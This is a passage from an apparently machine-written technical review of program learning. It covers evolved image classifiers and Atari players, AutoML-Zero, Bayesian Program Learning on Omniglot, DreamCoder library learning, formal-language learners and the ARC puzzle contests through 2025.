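In 168 comparisons with methods that do not use genetic programming, Bi and colleagues found that the evolved programs were significantly better in 160 and significantly worse in four. On the 38 faces and both sets of textures, no single descriptor performed nearly as well as the evolved programs, so much of the gain came from combining descriptors and filters. On the ten objects, and on a set of 40 faces that is not in the table, the evolved programs were less than one percentage point better than SIFT alone.

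The results for pretrained networks are hard to believe, and something was probably wrong with the set-up. A second such network, InceptionResNetV2, scored 12% on the 40 faces, where a simple classifier on the raw pixels scored 97%. The network's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 21 points, although a fixed network should turn the same picture into the same numbers every time. SIFT did give identical scores in all 30 runs. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that evolved programs can beat small networks trained from scratch on a few hundred pictures.

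Researchers have also combined the two approaches. Evans, Al-Sahaf and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic Programming and Gradient Descent*, used gradient descent to improve evolved classifiers, much as symbolic regression fits the constants in a formula. They tested this on four two-class data sets.

### Playing Atari games from the screen

A video game gives the player a score but not the right move for each screen, so the player has to find out by trial and error which actions raise the score. This is called *reinforcement learning*. From 2013, researchers had great success training neural networks this way to play old Atari games, which is called deep reinforcement learning.

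Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, tried Cartesian genetic programming on the same games. Each program had 40 nodes and received the red, green and blue channels of the screen as inputs. It had one output for each action, up to 18, and took the action with the highest output. The primitives came from arithmetic, statistics and list processing, with no image library.

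*Tangled program graphs* are another evolutionary method for these games. *Gegelati* (2020) credits them to Stephen Kelly and Malcolm Heywood. *Tangled Program Graphs as an alternative to DRL-based control algorithms for UAVs* (2024) explains how they work. Each graph consists of teams of small programs. For each new screen, every program in the first team calculates a number, called its bid. The program with the highest bid leads either to an action, which the player takes, or to another team, where the process repeats. Only the teams along this path have to run, so each decision needs little computation.

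Wilson and colleagues compared both methods with five deep networks and a professional human tester. The table gives the best of the five networks for each game.

| Game | Human tester | Best deep network | Tangled program graph | Cartesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,736 | 40,835 | – | 57,400 |
| Centipede | 11,963 | 4,881 | 34,732 | 24,708 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 2,251 | 5,156 | 2,568 |
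| Boxing | 4 | 77 | – | 38 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 39,097 | 1,368 | 724 |
| Space Invaders | 1,652 | 23,846 | – | 1,001 |
| Breakout | 32 | 767 | – | 13 |

The Cartesian programs beat all five networks on 18 of the 56 games listed, and the tangled program graphs did so on 10 of the 20 they played. On nine of those ten games, the human tester also beat the networks, so the graphs did best where the networks of the time were weak. The Cartesian programs' results varied widely even between similar games. In Pong they scored 20 and the best network scored 19, but in Breakout, where the player also has to hit a moving ball, they scored 13 and the best network scored 767.

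Some of the high scores came from very simple strategies. In Kung-Fu Master, the program crouches and punches almost all the time, with an occasional sideways step. One of the researchers tried this by hand and got a better score than by playing normally. An early program for Centipede ignores the screen. It moves to the bottom left corner, where few enemies reach it, and keeps firing. Later versions dodge some enemies but mostly return to the corner. Some programs were less crude. The one for Boxing reacts to its opponent's movements to trap it against the ropes.

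Wilson and colleagues blame the way evolution scores the programs. Fitness is the total score for the whole game, so a simple trick that scores well on average displaces more complex play that is still clumsy. They also cite an earlier evolutionary study of 61 games, in which players given random noise instead of the screen did best on seven games, while those given the pixels did best on only five.

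### Small programs that needed a lot of play

An evolved Atari player is much smaller than a deep network. Four numbers describe each of its 40 nodes and one more describes each output, so the largest program takes 178 numbers, while the deep networks had millions of parameters. But evolution could use almost as much data. Each run tested 10,000 programs for up to 18,000 frames each, for a total of up to 180 million frames per game, or about five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Deep networks of the time typically trained on about 200 million frames.

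Evolution uses these frames wastefully because it uses only the final score of each game, whereas a deep network can adjust its parameters many times during a game. Wilson and colleagues believed that their method needed less computing time than deep learning on similar hardware, since most of that time was spent running the games, but they did not measure this.

Deep reinforcement learning has improved greatly since then. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual benchmark, though it needed far more play than the earlier networks. A year later EfficientZero exceeded typical human scores on a set of 26 games after the equivalent of two hours of play on each, while the evolutionary runs could use several hundred times as much.

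According to *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026), a single tangled program graph later learned to play several Atari games, and newer versions control simulated robots. Genetic programming can produce a player that needs orders of magnitude less computation to run than a deep network. But according to the same paper, deep learning gives better results as the number of actions grows.

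### Evolving the learning algorithm

Evolution can also search for a program that learns. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google tried this with as little human knowledge as possible. They supplied 65 basic operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, all taught by the end of high school, and excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

Each candidate has three parts. The first sets the starting values in memory, the second makes a prediction for a picture, and the third changes the memory after seeing the right answer. A candidate's fitness is its accuracy on new pictures after it has learned from the training pictures. The population starts with empty programs, and mutations add, remove or change instructions.

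The tasks came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and trucks, with 8,000 pictures for training and 2,000 for scoring. To save time, Real and colleagues compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256.

Good candidates are extremely rare in such a large program space. Even for fitting a straight line, with only the necessary operations allowed, about one random program in ten million was acceptable. The main experiments therefore ran on 10,000 processors for five days. Each processor could test 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second on small tasks. At that speed, the processors would test 9 to 43 trillion candidates in total, though the larger tasks must have lowered that number.

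After Real and colleagues tuned its constants, the best algorithm was 84.1% accurate at telling apart pairs of classes in full-resolution images. With the same amount of computation spent on tuning, a two-layer neural network scored 82.2% and a linear classifier 77.7%. The evolved algorithm adds noise to the image, multiplies pairs of inputs together and adjusts a table of weights by following the slope of the error, which means that evolution rediscovered gradient descent. The short program specifies how to train, and most of the information about cats and trucks ends up in the weights.

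A two-layer network is a weak baseline for photographs. Networks that do well on photographs use *convolution*, which applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, and AutoML-Zero had no practical way to express convolution. It also had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

### Why this does not extend to large photographic collections

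Much of the success in these cases comes from the supplied operations. A 30-node Kartezio program, with two inputs and two settings per node, can be written in fewer than 1,000 bits. This is enough to choose and arrange operations that already detect edges, smooth out noise and separate touching objects. Adding the watershed as a fixed last step significantly improved the scores on tumour tissue with two of the three colour formats tested. In the classification tasks, the evolved programs relied on descriptors that people had spent years designing. AutoML-Zero worked without this help and needed an enormous search to slightly outperform a two-layer network.

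A program this short cannot learn much from a large collection of pictures. Kartezio's scores did not noticeably improve between 30 and 80 training pictures. Among the tasks of Bi and colleagues, accuracy was lowest on the one with the most pictures, 800 of eight facial expressions. The office objects, which were also hard, are closer to ordinary photographs than the textures are. A network with millions of parameters can store many more visual details, and gradient descent can adjust all its parameters at once.

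The search would also become slow. Testing Kartezio's 100,000 candidates on a million photographs, at a hundredth of a second per photograph, would take one processor about 32 years. More processors or smaller samples would reduce this time, but the program would still need suitable operations. A few pen strokes can describe a handwritten letter, but nobody has found a short list of standard filters that separates a thousand kinds of object in photographs. Neural networks learn their own filters for this from large collections of photographs, which a short program cannot use.

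## Learning a new handwritten character from one drawing, and learning the primitives themselves

A short program can describe a handwritten character, because someone drew it with a few pen strokes. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used this to build a system that can recognise a new character after a single example. In the cases so far, people wrote nearly all the primitives themselves. This system's primitives are small pen movements, which it learned from recordings of people drawing.

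### The Omniglot test

The Omniglot data set contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Some alphabets, such as Hebrew and Korean, are in everyday use, and others come from television shows and video games. Lake and colleagues paid people online to copy the characters with a mouse or trackpad, and collected 20 drawings of each. They also recorded the path of the cursor, so the data include the order and direction of the strokes.

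A learner may practise on 30 of the alphabets, which have 964 characters, and is tested only on the others. In each trial, the learner gets one drawing of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 drawings by another person, all from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people took ten trials each and got 18 of the 400 answers wrong, or 4.5%. They worked quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so careful people would probably make fewer mistakes.

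### A character as a program

Lake and colleagues call their method Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). A program for a character specifies the number of strokes, the small movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts. For T, the program could draw a horizontal line and then a vertical line that starts partway along the first. Running it with small random changes in shape, size and position gives another drawing of T, so one program covers the ways many people write T.

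The probabilities come from the practice alphabets. Lake and colleagues split the recordings wherever the pen paused and sorted the resulting movements, about 55,000 of them, into 1,250 primitives. They also counted how many strokes characters have and which movements tend to follow others. They estimated that half of all strokes start somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11% at the end of one, 5% at the start of one, and 34% independently. A program made of common choices is more probable and so has a shorter description, because each halving of the probability adds one bit to the description.

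To find programs for a drawing, BPL first thins the ink to lines one pixel wide. It then traces these lines with an imaginary pen, usually going straight on at a junction. It repeats this up to 150 times to get different ways of drawing the character. Each candidate gets a score based on Bayes' rule:

P(program | picture) ∝ P(program) × P(picture | program)

The first factor on the right is high for programs that resemble the way people usually write, and the second is high for programs that reproduce the ink. BPL keeps the five best programs and fine-tunes them.

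To compare the character with another drawing, BPL keeps the strokes of each program but slightly adjusts their shape, size and position to fit the other drawing as well as possible. In one illustration, the matching character scored −646 and two others scored −1,276 and −1,794, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. One drawing can be enough because a program has to account for its 11,025 pixels.

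BPL got 3.3% of the trials wrong, about 13 out of 400. People got five more wrong, a difference too small to show that BPL is better. Lake and colleagues also tested versions of BPL with components removed. The error rate rose to 14.0% when a character had to be one continuous stroke instead of a combination of parts, and to 11.0% when BPL had not learned how much drawings of the same character usually vary.

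BPL learns a new character from one drawing, but only after training on 19,280 drawings of 964 other characters, 20 of each. People also supplied the idea that characters consist of strokes, the four ways of placing a stroke, a model of how ink spreads, and the tracing procedure. The neural networks in the comparison trained on the pictures without the pen recordings, so BPL had an advantage in information as well as in method.

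### How neural networks caught up

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of attempts by other researchers. The table gives error rates on the original test. The last column is for networks also trained on altered copies of the drawings.

| Learner | 30 practice alphabets | 5 practice alphabets | 30 alphabets and altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
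| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Siamese network | – | – | 8.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

Much of the progress came from *meta-learning*, training a learner on many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The simple convolutional network of 2015 was trained to name the 964 characters, which is a different task from the test. A prototypical network is instead trained on thousands of small one-example tests made from the practice alphabets.

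The best network made fewer errors than BPL or people, but it needed more training data. Its developers rotated every character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each rotation as a new character, which raised the number of characters from 964 to 3,856. They also stretched and shifted the images at random. Lake and colleagues object that most people learn to read only one or a few alphabets. But rotated copies take almost no effort to make, while BPL needed recordings of how the pen moved.

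The results with five alphabets are better evidence for the value of programs. With only about 146 practice characters, BPL's error rate rose by about one percentage point, while the prototypical network's more than doubled. BPL still had the pen recordings, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the recordings from the benefit of the program structure.

Many researchers also used an easier test, in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets and look less alike. The prototypical network got only 4.0% wrong on it after training that included rotated copies. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) offered a harder replacement for Omniglot because recent methods were almost perfect on it. But *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) had repeated the view that networks could not match people on the original test without heavy use of altered copies. Both claims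 can be true because most published results were for the easier test.

BPL can do Omniglot's four other tasks with the same programs it uses for recognition. In three of them, judges tried to tell BPL's drawings from people's, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They were right 52% of the time when the task was to draw a new example of a character, 49% when it was to invent a character for a given alphabet, and 51% when it was to invent one freely. In the fourth, judges watched videos of the strokes being drawn and were right 59% of the time, so BPL's stroke order was less convincing than its finished drawings.

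By 2019, no neural network had attempted all five tasks. Networks could draw new examples of a character, but Lake and colleagues found that the results often varied too much or too little. They thought inventing characters freely was within reach for networks, but called inventing them for a given alphabet a wide-open problem. This assessment predates most of today's image generators, so it is weak evidence of what networks can do now. Still, a high recognition score did not mean a network had the other abilities, because a network trained only to compare characters has no way to draw one.

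### DreamCoder: building a library from solved tasks

BPL could learn its primitives because the recordings showed where the pen paused. Most tasks provide only inputs and outputs, with no record of the steps between them. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that finds new primitives in its own solutions.

DreamCoder starts with a set of tasks and a few basic primitives. It works in cycles of three phases. In the first, called waking, it searches for a program that solves each task, trying the most probable programs first. At the beginning it can solve only the easiest tasks.

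In the second phase, DreamCoder looks for pieces of code that its solutions share and adds them to its library as new primitives. Suppose it has solved "double every number in a list" and "subtract one from every number in a list" with programs of 12 operations each. Both programs use the same nine operations to go through the list one element at a time. If the library stores these nine once, under the name "map", each solution shrinks to four operations, "map" and the three that change each element. The library and the two solutions then contain 17 operations instead of 24. DreamCoder chooses the primitives that minimise this total, measured in bits. Storing a piece of code that occurs only once would not reduce the total, so DreamCoder leaves it out of the library.

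Shared code is often hard to see because the solutions express it in different ways. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each solution in many equivalent forms and looks for common pieces among them. In the real version of the "map" example, the programs could be rewritten in about 100 trillion ways. DreamCoder stores these in a structure with about a million nodes, using version space algebras, as FlashFill does. It can build this structure in minutes, whereas listing every version would take centuries.

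The third phase, called dreaming, trains a neural network to predict from a task's examples which primitives the solution will need. A typical set of 100 to 200 tasks is too small to train the network, so DreamCoder assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create new tasks, and trains the network on these as well as on the real tasks it has solved. As the library improves, the invented tasks become more like real ones.

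### From "filter" to sorting

One set of tasks had 218 problems about lists of numbers, each with 15 input-output pairs. Half the problems were for training and half for testing. DreamCoder first learned "filter", which keeps the elements of a list that meet some condition. With "filter" it could learn "maximum", since a number is the largest in a list if filtering the list for larger numbers leaves nothing. It then used "maximum" to learn a routine for the nth largest element. This made sorting easy, because a sorted list consists of the largest element, the second largest, and so on.

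The sorting program takes five function calls with the learned library, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls with only the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding that longer version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

The shorter program is easier to find even though the library is larger. With 20 choices at each step, there are about 4 × 10⁴¹ programs of 32 calls. If 20 learned routines raise the number of choices to 40, there are only about 100 million programs of five calls. The neural network makes up for the added choices by ruling out most of them.

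### What the library and the network each contribute

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder with each part removed in turn and compared it with other methods, including one that searched for 24 hours per task and one that stored whole solutions instead of shared pieces. The full system solved the most new tasks in every area they compared. The gap was largest for programs that draw pictures and programs that build towers of blocks, where DreamCoder learned to solve nearly 100% of the new tasks and no other version or method solved more than 60%. Versions with the network also built deeper libraries, since solving more tasks gives the compression step more solutions to compress.

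Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, after which a typical new task took 15 seconds. In the hardest experiment, DreamCoder started with little more than recursion and a few list operations from 1959 Lisp. It solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and reinvented standard functions such as "map" and "fold", but this took five days on 64 processors.

On text editing, DreamCoder can be compared with the systems that fill spreadsheet columns. It trained on 128 automatically generated tasks and was then tested on 108 problems from a 2017 competition, with ten minutes for each. It solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Under the competition's limits of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, while the best entrant, CVC4, solved 82.4%. CVC4 had a separate set of hand-picked primitives for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one library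 for all of them. Specialised systems such as FlashFill were still better, and solved practically all the text problems in later editions of the competition.

DreamCoder therefore replaced much of the work of designing a domain-specific language, but it still needed starting primitives, which for lists and text already included "map" and "fold". The user also has to supply a set of related tasks, and some must be easy enough to solve with the starting primitives alone, or there will be no solutions to compress into a library. Each task has few examples, but the 109 training tasks for lists contain more than 1,600 input-output pairs in total.

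### Later library learners

Finding the shared code was the slowest part to scale up, and later systems concentrated on it. Stitch, from 2023, searches a collection of programs directly for the piece of code that would most reduce their description length, adds it to the library, and repeats. According to *VeriBase* (2026), LILO combines Stitch with an LLM that helps write the programs, and automatically documents each new routine to make the library easier to read. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver apply the same idea to mathematics by building libraries of lemmas, small proved statements that later proofs can use. *VeriBase* extends the approach to theorems about software.

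A weakness of this approach is that it compresses only the solutions the search happened to find. Two tasks may have solutions with a lot in common, but if the search found different ones, the library won't include the common part. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) avoids this by asking whether there is a library in which every task has some solution. It proves that an algorithm can always answer certain versions of this question, though it doesn't follow that the algorithm is fast.

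Compression also selects routines based on past tasks, although a library is useful only for future ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how people and LLM-based models form new routines when tasks arrive one at a time and the next one is unknown. It cites an earlier study in which DreamCoder-style learning explained only part of how people reuse what they have built. The rest depended on other preferences, such as saving physical effort.

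An LLM can also write the library. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), the agent TheoryCoder-2 does this for planning tasks and adds to its library from one task to the next. People write only the first prompt, which describes the goal and gives simple examples of abstract actions. One such action is "eat", which applies to something not yet eaten and leaves it eaten. These examples are necessary because current LLMs otherwise tend to define actions that are too detailed or too broad.

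### Learning the rule behind a few strings

Researchers have also applied program learning to an old debate about how children learn language. Children hear a limited number of sentences but learn rules that cover an unlimited number. Some linguists have concluded that children must be born with detailed knowledge of grammar. In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi tested whether a general program learner could find such rules without that knowledge.

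They used 74 *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One, written aⁿbⁿ, contains strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. It resembles English sentences in which every "if" needs a "then". The learner gets strings from the language but is never told that a string is wrong. Its primitives, none of which is specific to grammar, include joining strings, taking the first character, testing whether two strings are equal, tossing a weighted coin, and calling a function, which allows recursion.

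For aⁿbⁿ, the system found a program that writes an a, runs itself again with probability 2/3, and then writes a b. This program can produce every string in the language and no others.

The learner can reject a simpler rule such as "any string of a's and b's" without negative examples because each program also assigns probabilities, which must add up to 1. A program that allows more strings must give them less probability on average. Suppose the examples are ab, aabb and aaabbb, and the looser program produces strings of the same lengths equally often but picks each letter with the toss of a fair coin. The three examples have 12 letters in total, so they are 2¹², or 4,096, times less probable under the looser program. The learner therefore prefers the program for aⁿbⁿ unless it is more than 12 bits longer.

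When the system succeeded, it usually needed fewer than ten strings. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, it was nearly perfect after about ten, while a learner that only memorised strings would need about 100,000 to score as well. It learned the infinite language a, aa, aaa, ... more easily than the finite one that stops at aaa, because the infinite one has a shorter program. It failed on the language of all strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which is easy to describe in words but takes a long program with these primitives.

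The search took between one minute and seven days per language. The most realistic test was a small textbook grammar of English, with parts of speech in place of words. The system came close to the right grammar after a few hundred strings, but this search ran on 90 processor threads for seven days. Yang and Piantadosi say it is not clear how to extend the method to a vocabulary of thousands of words.

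Kodner, Caplan and Yang, in *Another model not for the learning of language*, object to how the pair measured success. The score considers only the 25 most probable strings, many of which were in the training data, so a program could get the rare strings wrong and still score well. A trigram model, which predicts each symbol from the two before it and cannot represent English grammar, also scores well on several of the languages. In *Reply to Kodner et al*, Piantadosi and Yang answer that their critics misdescribe the model, which never converts its programs into the simpler kind of grammar that the critics mention. That correction does not answer the objection to the score. A better defence is that anyone can read the programs and see, for example, that the one for aⁿbⁿ is right for strings of any length.

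### Giving a neural network the same preference

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer the preference for short programs into a neural network. They wrote a random generator of formal languages that produces languages with short definitions more often, and used it for meta-learning. In each round, they trained a copy of the network on one random language, tested the copy on new strings from that language, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a copy would learn that language better next time. They ran up to 25,000 rounds.

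McCoy and Griffiths tested it on 56 of Yang and Piantadosi's languages, none of which it had practised on. It needed nearly as few strings as the program learner and was much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language. An identical network with ordinary random starting values needed about ten times as many strings.

Unlike the program learner, the network could also handle real English. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. With all the data, practice hardly improved its perplexity, which was 19.67 against 19.75 for the ordinary network. Practice helped more when data were scarce, lowering the perplexity of a small network trained on 1/32 of the text from 57.4 to 51.2. The practised network was also generally better at sentences with several layers of repetition, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen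 is blue", which resemble patterns in the artificial languages.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network never acquired such a preference. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the strings of each language. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, the network fitted the training strings better but did worse on new ones, and this happened to some degree in all 56 languages. The comment also objects to the score, which is again based on only the 25 most frequent strings. After training on 1,000 strings of aⁿbⁿ, the network had a perfect score but could tell where a string should end only up to n = 38. With 100,000 strings, the limit was 45, although a network of this type can in principle count without any limit.

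These results show that the network does not learn as the program learner does, but it may still have gained something useful. After only ten strings, none with n above 4, it placed the end of the string correctly up to n = 51. The practised and ordinary networks differed only in their starting values, so the tenfold saving must come from those values, although the lenient score makes the exact size of the saving uncertain.

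Much of the data efficiency in these experiments therefore comes from what the learner acquires before it gets the new examples, and a neural network can store some of it. BPL first practiced on 19,280 drawings, DreamCoder on 109 list tasks, and the network on thousands of artificial languages. Explicit programs can reduce the practice needed, as BPL's results with five alphabets suggest, and Yang and Piantadosi's learner had no practice at all, only primitives and a preference for short programs. With explicit programs, that preference also applies throughout learning, because length counts against every candidate, whereas the network's starting values lose influence as training continues.

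## Grid puzzles with two to six examples: the ARC contests from 2019 to December 2026

Practice helped BPL and DreamCoder because their new tasks resembled the old ones. Handwritten characters share strokes, and list programs share routines. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI), a set of puzzles meant to make such practice much less useful. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

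Chollet thought that high skill at one task, such as Go, is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it with enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only the "core knowledge" that children typically have before the age of four. This includes the ideas that the world contains separate objects, that one can count them, and that shapes can touch or enclose each other.

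### The format and one puzzle

Each example is a pair of grids, an input and its output. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as digits. A puzzle has two to six examples, usually about three, and one or more test inputs. The solver must produce the whole output grid for each test input, including its size, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The first contest allowed three attempts per test input, and later ones allow two. There are 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour a full-size grid, so guessing has practically no chance of success.

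Here is a small invented puzzle in this format, with dots for the background:

```
Example 1                Example 2                Test input

. . . . .      . 3       4 . . . .      1 1 1     6 6 . .
. 3 . . .  →   3 3       . . 1 1 1  →   1 . .     . 6 . 8  →  ?
. 3 3 . .                . . . . 1                . 6 . 8
. . . . 2                . . . . .
. . . . 2
```

The output is the larger shape, cut out and mirrored. With suitable primitives, the program is

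mirror(crop(largest(objects(grid))))

Here "objects" splits the grid into connected shapes, "largest" keeps the one with the most cells, "crop" removes everything around it, and "mirror" swaps left and right. For the test input, the program returns a grid with the rows "6 6", "6 ." and "6 .".

The solver needs both examples to rule out other rules. A quarter turn anticlockwise, instead of mirroring, also fits the first example, but it would make the second output three rows high instead of two. "Keep the highest shape" fits the first example too, but fails on the second, where the highest shape is the single 4.

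The original collection had 800 public puzzles and 100 private ones used to score contests. Two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

### The search that won in 2020

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won the first contest in 2020 without machine learning. He wrote 142 functions that transform grids. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes how his program combined them. It applied the functions to the example inputs, stored the results in a graph, and could then apply the functions to any stored result. If a result matched the outputs of all the examples, the chain of functions that led to it was a solution. If nothing matched exactly, a second stage stacked several results, chosen to leave as few wrong cells as possible.

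This works only for short chains. With 142 functions there are about 20,000 chains of two, 2.9 million of three and 407 million of four. The program for the invented puzzle has four steps, so finding it would already take a lot of computation, unless one of the hand-written functions did two of the steps at once.

Wind's program solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and learning systems did worse for years. One used decision trees to predict where to crop a grid, and solved 7%. Researchers first tried DreamCoder on 36 of the easier puzzles, with five primitives. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave DreamCoder a larger language and a better network, and it solved three times as many puzzles as the earlier version. They also found that LLMs and search solved different puzzles, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

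*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) puts the best scores of this period at roughly 20% to 30%. Neural networks overtook hand-written search in the 2024 contest, after search had led for about four years.

### Training on the puzzle itself

The 2024 winners, a team called the ARChitects, scored 53.5% on the 100 private puzzles. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it kept its code private. Both contests ran offline, so teams could not send the puzzles to a large commercial model. In 2024, each team's program could use one graphics processor for up to 12 hours.

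The ARChitects first trained an LLM to write output grids as text. They then used *test-time training*, which meant training the LLM further on each new puzzle's examples before asking it for an answer. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) summarises the method.

Three examples are very few for gradient descent, but they can be turned into many training tasks. One method, which Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tested on ARC, is to hide each example in turn and train the network to predict it from the other two, which gives three tasks. Rotating and mirroring the whole puzzle gives eight versions of each task, or 24 in all. Swapping the nine non-background colours gives up to 362,880 versions of each of those 24. The copies contain no new observations, but they build in a human-supplied inductive bias, the assumption that a turned or recoloured puzzle is still a sensible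 puzzle.

The ARChitects used the same assumption to choose an answer. They collected the grids to which the network gave a high enough probability, then checked each grid's probability again after rotating or mirroring the puzzle. A correct answer should remain probable in every version, but a mistake that depends on the order in which the network reads the cells often will not.

Other researchers in 2024 had LLMs write programs. Ryan Greenblatt sampled many Python programs for each puzzle from GPT-4o and kept those that reproduced all the examples. The BARC project had an LLM write new puzzle generators, then used the resulting puzzles to train one model to write programs and another to write the output grid directly. Searching for programs this way still means looking for one that fits the examples, but the language is all of Python and the search tries only programs the LLM is likely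 to generate. Here too, as Nguyen and Trinh point out, a program can reproduce every example and still produce the wrong output for the test input.

SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, took this further in 2025 by training the LLM on records of its own searches. The LLM proposes and revises programs, then trains on what it tried, so that its next search starts from better guesses. It does not need a DSL or a collection of ready-made solutions. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the contests, gives SOAR's result on the original puzzles as up to 52%. (Its later technical report words this as an improvement "by up to 52%", which would be a different claim.)

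### Harder puzzles and three sets of scores

In early 2025 the Foundation replaced the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with a harder collection, ARC-AGI-2. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. The methods of 2024 scored only in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, though at least two members of the public solved each puzzle.

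ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, and a score means little without the name of the set. Anyone can download the public set. Despite its name, the contest's "public leaderboard" ranks teams by their scores on the semi-private set, whose puzzles are not public. Scores on the private set decide the final ranking.

Scores on the three sets are not directly comparable. Developers can adjust their systems to the public puzzles, which may also be in an LLM's training data. Teams can also make many submissions to the leaderboard and report the best. With 120 puzzles, a system that can solve 24% of such puzzles will often score four percentage points above or below that by chance. Even so, the scores can be close. The solver described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) scored 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private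 one.

The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set and spent $0.20 per puzzle on computing. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. NVARC used the ARChitects' method with a network of up to 4 billion parameters, which it trained beforehand on 3.26 million altered copies of puzzles, many of them synthetic.

Commercial LLMs, which had no such limit on computing, were already ahead. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having it repeatedly check and revise its answers, which increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30.

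Part of this success may have come from familiarity with similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits in a puzzle by the right colour names, such as green for 3, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model must have trained on a good deal of ARC data. Such training is different from memorising the private answers, but it does mean that these models had practised on puzzles of this kind. Chollet had tried to design the puzzles so that practice would not help, and ARC Prize could not say how much it had helped here.

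### Small networks and CompressARC

Two of the three main paper prizes in 2025 went to papers on very small networks with no pretraining on text. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters. It starts with a provisional answer and a set of working values. The network updates the working values several times, then uses them to revise the answer, and it can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. Reusing one small network allows a long calculation with few parameters.

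| Network | Trains on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 76,000 parameters | The one puzzle it has to solve | 20% | 4% |
| TRM, 7 million parameters | ARC puzzles and similar ones | 45% | 8% |
| Simplified TRM | The same as TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |

The third row comes from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), which also mentions a larger relative of TRM that trained for twice as long and reached 53.8% and 16.0%. The last row comes from *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, in which Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. These networks are cheap, but only the first fully fits the description "without pretraining", because the others train on hundreds of other ARC puzzles before or while they solve the new ones.

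CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, starting from random parameters for each one. Like many program learners, it searches for a short description of the puzzle, but it does so by gradient descent.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the known grids of a puzzle to a receiver who has a copy of the untrained network. The sender could transmit parameter settings for the network, some numbers to feed into it, and a correction for every cell it gets wrong. If the network has learned the rule, this message can be much shorter than a list of all the cells. Shortening the message by gradient descent requires a measure of each part's length that changes smoothly.

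For the cells, the network's output is a probability for each colour. If the right colour has probability p, specifying it takes

−log₂ p bits

A network with no information about the answer gives each of the ten colours a probability of 0.1, so encoding each cell takes 3.3 bits and a grid of 100 cells takes 332. If the probability of the right colour rises to 0.99 in every cell, the grid takes 1.5 bits. Small changes to the parameters slightly change the probability of the right colour, so gradient descent can improve the network even when its best guess is still wrong.

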